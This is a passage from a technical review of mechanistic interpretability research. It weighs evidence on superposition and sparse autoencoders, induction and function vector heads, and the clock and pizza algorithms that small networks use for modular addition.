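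The toy model also assumes a definite list of features, because the experimenter writes the list. In a language model, a sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several latents and still score well. Shi and colleagues also list absorption and instability between random starts as documented failures. Absorption happens when a specific latent takes over part of a more general one's role, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions of length one at right angles, and adds them for text about dogs. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on such text. A single latent that points along the sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours a "dog" latent that includes "animal", and the "animal" latent stays inactive on text about dogs.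 Someone who ablated the "animal" latent would see no effect on that text and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature there.

In this example, every dog is an animal, whereas the basic toy model makes its features independent. The failure comes from the autoencoder's penalty, so it doesn't show that the network lacks an "animal" direction. This makes the results of sparse autoencoders hard to interpret as a test of superposition. Poor results may mean that a network's features aren't sparse directions, or that they are and the method can't find them. Better reconstruction won't show which is true, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale from "some decoder can read it" up to "the account predicts the results of new interventions". If intervening on a recovered feature changes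 behaviour, that feature is a cause of the behaviour, but this doesn't make the whole dictionary a correct list of what the network represents. The claim that a language model stores a vast number of abstract features in the way the toy model does has real support, but it is still a how-possibly explanation.

### From overlapping directions to scaling laws

Superposition may also explain why larger language models have lower losses. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapted the toy model by making some features more common than others. It also changed the training rule to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. With ordinary weight decay, the model represented only the most common features, but with a reversed version that pulled the length of each feature's vector towards one, it represented nearly all of them.

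With little superposition, most of the loss comes from features the network doesn't store. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, a network that stores the m most common features has a loss proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 per cent. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

With strong superposition, nearly every feature has a direction, and most of the loss comes from interference. When ν directions of length one share m dimensions, at least one pair has an overlap (the size of its dot product) of

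√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. For ν much larger than m, this is about 1/√m. Interference contributes the square of the overlap to the loss, so the loss is proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. In the toy experiments this held for several quite different frequency distributions. It failed when the frequencies were very uneven (α above about 1.5), where the loss fell faster.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final table of weights, which turns hidden activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

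L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the toy model's value of 1, but each is lower by more than its stated uncertainty.

Part of this result is nearly certain. The model's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens but its space has only a few thousand dimensions, so if it gives most tokens a direction, those directions can't all be at right angles and many must overlap. Tokens are also features that anyone can list, which avoids the main difficulty with sparse autoencoders.

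The step from overlap to loss is less secure. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement shows that the token directions are spread out but doesn't show that training arranged them as it does in the toy model. The toy model leaves out the transformer layers, which also contribute to the loss. Larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that loss from limited depth falls at about the same rate as loss from limited width. Two systems can also share an exponent and have different mechanisms, as magnets and fluids do. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fits support an empirical connection but that its mechanism is not yet established.

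To separate these possibilities by intervention, researchers could train language models that differ only in width, or only in how strongly the training rule encourages superposition, and check whether overlap and loss change together as the toy model predicts. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka that comes closer to this test. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that below a critical width the loss stopped at a floor, which they attributed to discarded features. For now, superposition is a how-possibly explanation of the scaling law as a whole, and the exponent it predicts is close to right.

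### Geometry the toy model did not predict

In the basic toy model, every feature has a single direction, and independent features spread out to avoid interference. Language models contain more structure. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which a quantity varies along a curve in activation space, and others in which one concept occupies several dimensions. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, it would need two dimensions for them, and their order around the circle would carry information that a list of seven separate features would leave out.

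This failure comes partly from the artificial data. Elhage and colleagues had already found in experiments that correlated features can point in similar directions, and that some pairs merge into one. Shi and colleagues report that later toy models with richer correlations form clusters and cycles like those in language models, because correlated features can help to reconstruct one another. Luo and Chua recommend testing an idealization by making it slightly more realistic. Doing that with the data shows that interference is not always harmful, and that assuming independent features affected the results. It doesn't show how common curves and clusters are in real networks.

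A toy model can also mislead because it is so small. Researchers at Anthropic trained a related model on a limited number of examples and found that it memorized small datasets and learned general features from large ones. From about 1,000 to 10,000 examples, it seemed to do neither, and they worried that this contradicted the idea that features are directions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal research notes, traced the anomaly to failed training. The researchers tried a range of learning rates and found that memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. They attributed the failure to the small number of hidden dimensions, which makes good solutions hard to reach, and expected it to be much less common in realistic networks.

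### The compressed computation dispute

A network has to compute with features as well as store them, and computing can need more room than storing. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network able to compute any task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Elhage and colleagues had trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, and when the features were rare enough, every neuron served several features.

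*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the 2025 paper on splitting a network's weights into components, introduced another example, called compressed computation. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero. For each input x, it has to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x past the neurons, so they only have to supply the 100 ReLU functions. If the 50 neurons computed 50 of these functions exactly and ignored the rest, the loss would be 0.083 per nonzero input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Its designers warned that this might not be quite the same as computation in superposition.

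Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the source of the advantage in the residual connection. The network represented its inputs as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read its outputs along the same directions. Random directions are not exactly at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. To reach the correct output, the neurons had to supply

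ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M corrects for the leaks. Nobody had intended this second task. A network can lower its loss by correcting the largest leaks, without computing any extra ReLU functions.

The team tested this explanation by changing M while keeping the ReLU task the same. The network's advantage over the 0.083 baseline grew with the size of M, up to a point, and vanished when they set M to zero. The team also trained a network with the leaks and then continued its training on the clean task. Its loss immediately rose to the baseline or above, which suggests that the leaks did more than help training find a solution that would work without them. The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest patterns in M. The team had not worked out the full mechanism, but these experiments are strong evidence that the advantage came from the leaks.

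Computation in superposition was therefore only a how-possibly explanation of the toy network itself. The obvious account of the network's success was wrong, even though the network had only one hidden layer and its designers had written the task and knew every weight. A toy model can need the same kind of causal testing as the network it represents.

Removing the leaks did not make the neurons compute in superposition. With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Under squared error, errors of 1 and 0 give a lower total loss than two errors of 0.8 (1 against 1.28). Under the fourth power, they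 give a higher total loss (1 against 0.82), so it is better to compute every function roughly than to ignore half of them.

The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature strongly activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the largest output switched to the other feature. They then rebuilt the network from the list of sets and three numbers. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, while a network that ignored half the functions had about 28 times the loss. The researchers don't fully understand the remaining variation in the weights, but the main mechanism passed both tests, so this is a how-actually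 explanation of the toy model.

It is unclear whether language models compute in this way. Developers don't train language models on the fourth power of an error, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same kind of solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried, including 2.5. They leave open whether the solution also forms in networks with several layers or more realistic tasks. Repeating their swap test in a language model would require a reliable list of the model's features, which sparse autoencoders have not yet provided.

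## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic analysed a toy transformer and found a small circuit that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Researchers have since found the same kind of circuit in language models with billions of weights. The stronger claim that this circuit accounts for most of what language models learn from their prompts is less well supported. Showing that a network contains a mechanism requires different evidence from showing how much of a behaviour that mechanism produces.

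### Transformers with only attention

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs was a major simplification, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but it let the researchers multiply out the remaining weights and follow every path from the input tokens to the predictions.

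A model with no attention layers predicts from the current token alone, so the most it can learn is which tokens usually follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a one-layer model, a head can also attend to an earlier token, so its weights amount to a huge table of three-token patterns. The table has some odd errors. For example, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because where it attends and what it predicts are determined separately.

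Ten of the 12 heads in one single-layer model mostly copied, making whatever token they attended to more likely to appear next. But a one-layer model can't look up which token followed the current one last time, so it can only use general statistics to select an earlier token to copy. A two-layer model can look this up because heads in its second layer can use the output of heads in the first.

### How an induction head works

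Barez and colleagues give the example sequence A B C A B. If the pattern continues, the next token is C, and predicting that token requires two attention heads.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The stream at the third position then contains both C and a record that B came just before. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final B matches any position whose record is B. The head therefore attends to the third position and copies C, which makes the model more likely to predict C next.

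The difference from an ordinary head is in the keys. The attention score from position j to position i is

score(j, i) = q(t_j) · k(t_(i−1))

where t_j is the token at position j. An ordinary head would use k(t_i), so a search for B would find the earlier B and not the token after it. Suppose a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. The head's attention weights are proportional to e^score, so the third position gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97 per cent of the attention.

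Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also had the mathematical signature of matching a token with itself and then making that token more likely.

Even so, the simple account leaves a lot out. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research tested a similar account on a two-layer attention-only model. They replaced the activations that the account treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then measured how much of the model's performance remained. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, the simple account preserved 35 per cent of the performance. A revised account preserved 86 per cent. Among other changes, it allowed the head to compare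 three consecutive tokens instead of one.

### Thirty-four models and a sudden change

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. One way to measure it is to give the model several worked examples of a task and check whether it gets the next one right, which is called few-shot accuracy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used a broader measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The paper proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, might produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

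"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion weights. Nobody could read the mechanism from the large models' weights, so the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make that token more likely to be predicted next.

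In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a typical token, the model assigns the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

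Olsson and colleagues warned that something else could have caused both changes. Perhaps the models had just learned to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend neighbouring keys:

k_j → s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The key at a position can now carry information about the previous token without relying on an earlier head. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it and two-layer models should show it sooner, and both predictions were correct.

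The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, which is strong causal evidence. In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contributed, but the researchers considered the evidence that they contributed most of the effect only suggestive, because attention and MLPs can interact.

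For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. They relied on correlation, the resemblance to small models and a few striking examples, and called their overall case circumstantial. One head in the 13-billion-weight model lined up words across English, French and German sentences. Another, given made-up lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Both heads also passed the random-sequence test. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

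### The mechanism in larger models

Later evidence supports the claim that induction heads exist outside the toy model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models; a random head would score about 0.01. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies three induction heads in a trained model, along with the previous-token heads that feed them. Induction heads are also part of the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete names.

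A high score shows that a head behaves like an induction head, but not always how it does so. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Someone who found the behaviour in GPT-2 and assumed the toy model's mechanism could ablate the wrong earlier head.

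The conditions under which induction heads form carry over from small models to larger ones too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before they appear is roughly

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts in each training step and C is their length in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts raises this by 55 per cent. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and the smallest models had only two layers.

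Aoyama and colleagues also selected training text with fewer repeated word pairs. This made the induction heads weaker, and at the lowest level of repetition they didn't form. Repetition is therefore the kind of variable Hitchcock and Woodward look for in a deep explanation.

### Function vector heads

The challenge to the stronger claim came from a mechanism found in full language models, without a toy model. Teams led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel discovered that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task its prompt demonstrates, now called a function vector. For instance, if researchers average the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts about antonyms, then add the resulting vector to a prompt with no examples, the model produces antonyms.

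To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Heads with a large effect are called function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For each kind, they selected the 2 per cent of heads with the highest scores, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores were still related: in most models, the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's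 score.

Because of this correlation, ablating only one kind of head could give misleading results. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing a few induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32 per cent on abstract patterns. Some of those heads may have mattered because they also carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They replaced between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads with their average outputs and tested it on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had identified the function vector heads on 26 other tasks to avoid circularity.

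In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads hurt it badly. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and function vector heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar.

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads, because they were chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks, while induction heads were chosen for their attention to random tokens. We should therefore expect function vector heads to do better on a few-shot test. But the difference in selection doesn't explain why removing induction heads did so little damage in the larger models.

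In models with more than 345 million weights, however, induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the token-loss difference, more than function vector heads did. The gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent contradiction came from using "in-context learning" for two different things.

### Do function vector heads start as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

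Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. If so, a model might need induction heads to develop few-shot learning, even though it hardly needs them for few-shot learning once trained. Yin and Steinhardt also considered that the heads might perform several functions at once and only seem to change from one to another. Deciding between these possibilities required intervening on training.

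Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, stopped a model of one billion weights from learning at any position where copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens would give the right answer. These positions made up 31.7 per cent of the training text. By step 5,000, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model that skipped the same number of positions at random scored 93.5 per cent, so training on fewer positions didn't cause the drop.

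The altered model never went through the sudden change, and only one of its heads scored above 80 per cent for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. It still developed function vector heads. On 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6 per cent. When the researchers removed examples that contained the right answer, the altered model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1 per cent. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

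This is good evidence that few-shot learning of this kind doesn't need strong induction heads to form abruptly. Weaker induction heads could still help it develop, because some heads in the altered model attended to the right positions. Şahin and colleagues also explained why the older measure, the token-loss difference, had suggested that induction heads were responsible. Text is so repetitive that this measure mostly tracks copying. When they calculated it only on tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden jump disappeared.

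Sabry and Belz did the opposite experiment by adding short copied sequences to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. This strengthened the induction heads but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. Removing the top induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones, but the relative damage was greatest in the models trained on natural text alone. So a mechanism can become more active without the model relying on it more.

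### How much is a share worth?

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models in the 3-billion-weight class: an ordinary transformer, one grown during training by duplicating its layers, and a looped one that reused a block of layers. The results confirmed Yin and Steinhardt's main finding that function vector heads matter more for few-shot learning and induction heads more for the token-loss difference. But the grown and looped models depended on induction heads more than the ordinary one did. How much a mechanism contributes to a behaviour thus depends partly on how developers build the network, and a figure for one model may not apply to another of the same size.

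The share also depends on which heads the experimenter groups together. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressors raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.25 and removing the suppressors raised them by 0.29, but removing both groups left them almost unchanged, so an experiment that ablated only the combined group would have missed both effects.

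Researchers also disagree about what should count as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens and handle tasks such as translating words. Ablating the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Olsson and colleagues had expected induction to work on abstract content as well as literal tokens, so heads like these support part of their proposal, even though a test on random tokens may miss them.

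Function vectors might be a product of abstract induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, using patterns such as ABA and ABB. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent on ABA and from 11 to 89 per cent on ABB. With the abstract induction heads disabled, the vector still gave 65 per cent on ABA and 89 per cent on ABB. The vector can therefore replace much of what those heads supply, as we would expect if they normally help to produce it. Two patterns in one model are too few to show that function vectors in general arise this way.

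### What the toy model got right

From the mechanism found in the toy model, researchers could predict that one ordinary layer is not enough and that blending the keys should remove this limit, and they could test both predictions in other models. A list of important heads in a large model probably would not have led anyone to that architectural change. For the copying of repeated sequences, the toy model's how-possibly explanation has become a how-actually explanation in many larger networks, but GPT-2's alternative wiring shows that the same mechanism can't be assumed in every network.

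The toy model couldn't show how important induction heads would be in a network with more mechanisms available. Olsson and colleagues noted that the two-layer model seemed to have no other mechanism that could be driving its in-context learning. Induction heads accounted for a large share of that learning partly because the simplification had removed the alternatives. In Strevens's terms, leaving out the MLPs and the extra layers makes little difference to how an induction head works but a large difference to how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it.

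Measurements on larger networks corrected the estimate, but they didn't replace the toy model with a full circuit description. Function vector heads matter for few-shot learning, and their outputs can set which task the model performs, but we know much less about how they work out the task from the examples. For an induction head, we can explain step by step why it predicts C after A B C A B. The correction also required testing a range of model sizes, because at 70 million weights Yin and Steinhardt's ablations gave no strong reason to consider one kind of head more important than the other. The difference became clear only as the models grew.

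## Modular addition, and whether language models add the same way

Researchers can explain an induction head step by step, but it is only one part of a larger network. In 2023, a small team tried to explain a whole network that it had trained only to add numbers on a circular scale. Later work found a gap in the explanation, though people often call this network fully understood. It also found several other ways to solve the task, and showed that language models use some of the same elements when they add.

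Modular addition starts again from zero when the sum reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

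### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add a and b, it has to add their angles, which it can do by multiplying the stored values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c. The score for c is

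cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

For 2 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees. The number 2 is at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59. The number 4 is at 288 degrees, with a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The formulas give a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of 0.95 for the sum, so the sum is at 72 degrees. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the network outputs 1.

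With a modulus of 113, any single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

### Deleting frequencies

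Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, revealed such waves throughout the network's weights and activations. A sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network computes its answers this way.

Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any of the other 51 did not. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal had been slightly harmful. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, carried the answer to the output. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally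 likely.

The explanation therefore passes both of the ablation checks that circuits rarely pass together, but it leaves out a step inside the MLP. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and they approximated most of its neurons with simple formulas. They didn't explain how the neurons multiply sines and cosines when they can only add their inputs and cut off negative values.

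### Grokking

Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed, sudden generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used their ablations to define two measures of what happened before the jump. Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs without using the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it was replacing its memorized answers with the trigonometric method. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary loss hardly changed on either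 the training pairs or the unseen ones, so nobody could have seen the change from the network's answers. The sudden improvement came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

These measures can't forecast grokking, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually build such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

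Varma and colleagues, whose 2023 work Barez and colleagues review, proposed a theory of why the trigonometric method wins. They explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one under weight decay. Memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, while the general method needs weights of the same size however many pairs there are, so below some amount of data, memorizing should need the smaller weights. They predicted that a network that had already generalized would lose the ability if training continued on too few pairs ("ungrokking"), and that a network trained on an amount near that threshold would generalize only partly ("semi-grokking"). Experiments then confirmed both predictions. The theory explains something about training that the circuit description alone could not, though the description helped to identify the two competing circuits.

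The useful structure may appear before grokking. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined simpler networks, without attention, that had learned from heavily mislabelled data and gave the right answer only 0.4 per cent of the time. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights (how far each wave is shifted) and put them into an idealized network, which was 95.8 per cent accurate. They concluded that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. That may be too strong, because the researchers supplied the form of the idealized network. The experiment shows that the trained weights contained the right phases, but the original network could not use them well.

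### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and found a different algorithm in a very similar network. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other always gave both numbers the same attention weight, so it could only add their representations before the MLP.

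This second network used what they call the pizza algorithm. It also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between a and b. All the pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which thin slice of the pizza, contains the midpoint. It needs absolute values to do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly. The score for an answer is

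|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 5, both 3 + 3 and 2 + 4 equal 1. For 3 + 3, the factor is 1 and the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the nearest wrong one. For 2 + 4, the factor is 0.31, so the margin falls to 0.21. The method works worst when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

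Both networks were perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues needed other evidence to distinguish them. In a pizza network, slightly changing the representation of a has the same effect on the scores as making the same change to b, because only their average matters. The two effects measured 99 per cent similar in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent similar in the other. Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as its formula implies, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

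Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the learned attention the network kept, from none to all. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched later. An engineer can therefore use these two settings, both chosen before training, to predict which algorithm a network is likely to learn. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether the numbers lay on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and nobody had worked out how they added.

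The pizza account was itself incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in a supposed pizza network's scores, and the pizza formula for only 86 per cent. Its neurons responded weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one. This added a term to the scores proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

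For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the first part of this term is 0.81, which helps the right answer where the pizza is weak. For 3 + 3 it is −1, which slightly reduces an already large margin. Zhong and colleagues revealed the pizza by isolating one circle, which also removed the doubled frequency, the correction that makes the pizza's output look like a clock's.

Yip and colleagues also explained what the MLP does in these networks. Each neuron's wave has a different phase φ, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be the integral

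∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

taken once around the circle. In their main network, the actual sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent. Here an idealization, infinite width, gives a person a way to understand 512 neurons at once, and the researchers could measure how much error it introduced.

Later researchers have relied on fit more cautiously. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that either formula explained 81 per cent of the variation in the other's scores. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence against the other. To identify which formula their own networks used, the researchers tested whether the right answer's score depended on the difference between a and b, and found that it hardly did.

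Whether the clock and the pizza are different also depends on how abstractly we describe them. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claim that both simple MLPs and transformers implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves. Such a shared description may be enough to explain why the network combines several frequencies, but someone planning to ablate the multiplication step needs to know whether it is in the attention heads or the MLP.

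### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Researchers have also disagreed about identical networks trained on a related task. The task is to combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 120 possible shuffles, and unlike in addition, the order in which two are combined can change the result.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and each group of operations has a limited number of basic ones. Modular addition fits the same scheme, with basic matrices that rotate the plane, so multiplying two of them adds their angles. In the main network, patterns from just two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, and deleting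 the rest did not change the loss.

Networks trained from different random starts learned different representations, and in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only weakly, since all these networks use mechanisms from one family, but studying one network won't reveal which of those mechanisms another has learned.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design on the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send object 1 to place 5. A neuron for that set receives a number from each input shuffle, and the two numbers cancel if and only if the combined shuffle belongs to the set. If the neuron fires,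 the combined shuffle cannot send object 1 to place 5. Together, the 25 combinations of object and place identify any shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this by changing the signs of the two numbers. If the numbers have to cancel, reversing one sign should ruin the network's performance, but reversing both should not. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed one and stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should distinguish zero from nonzero values more cleanly, and the loss fell further. The matrix account gave no reason to expect this improvement.

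The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results are weak evidence for it, because another mechanism could produce similar results. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction.

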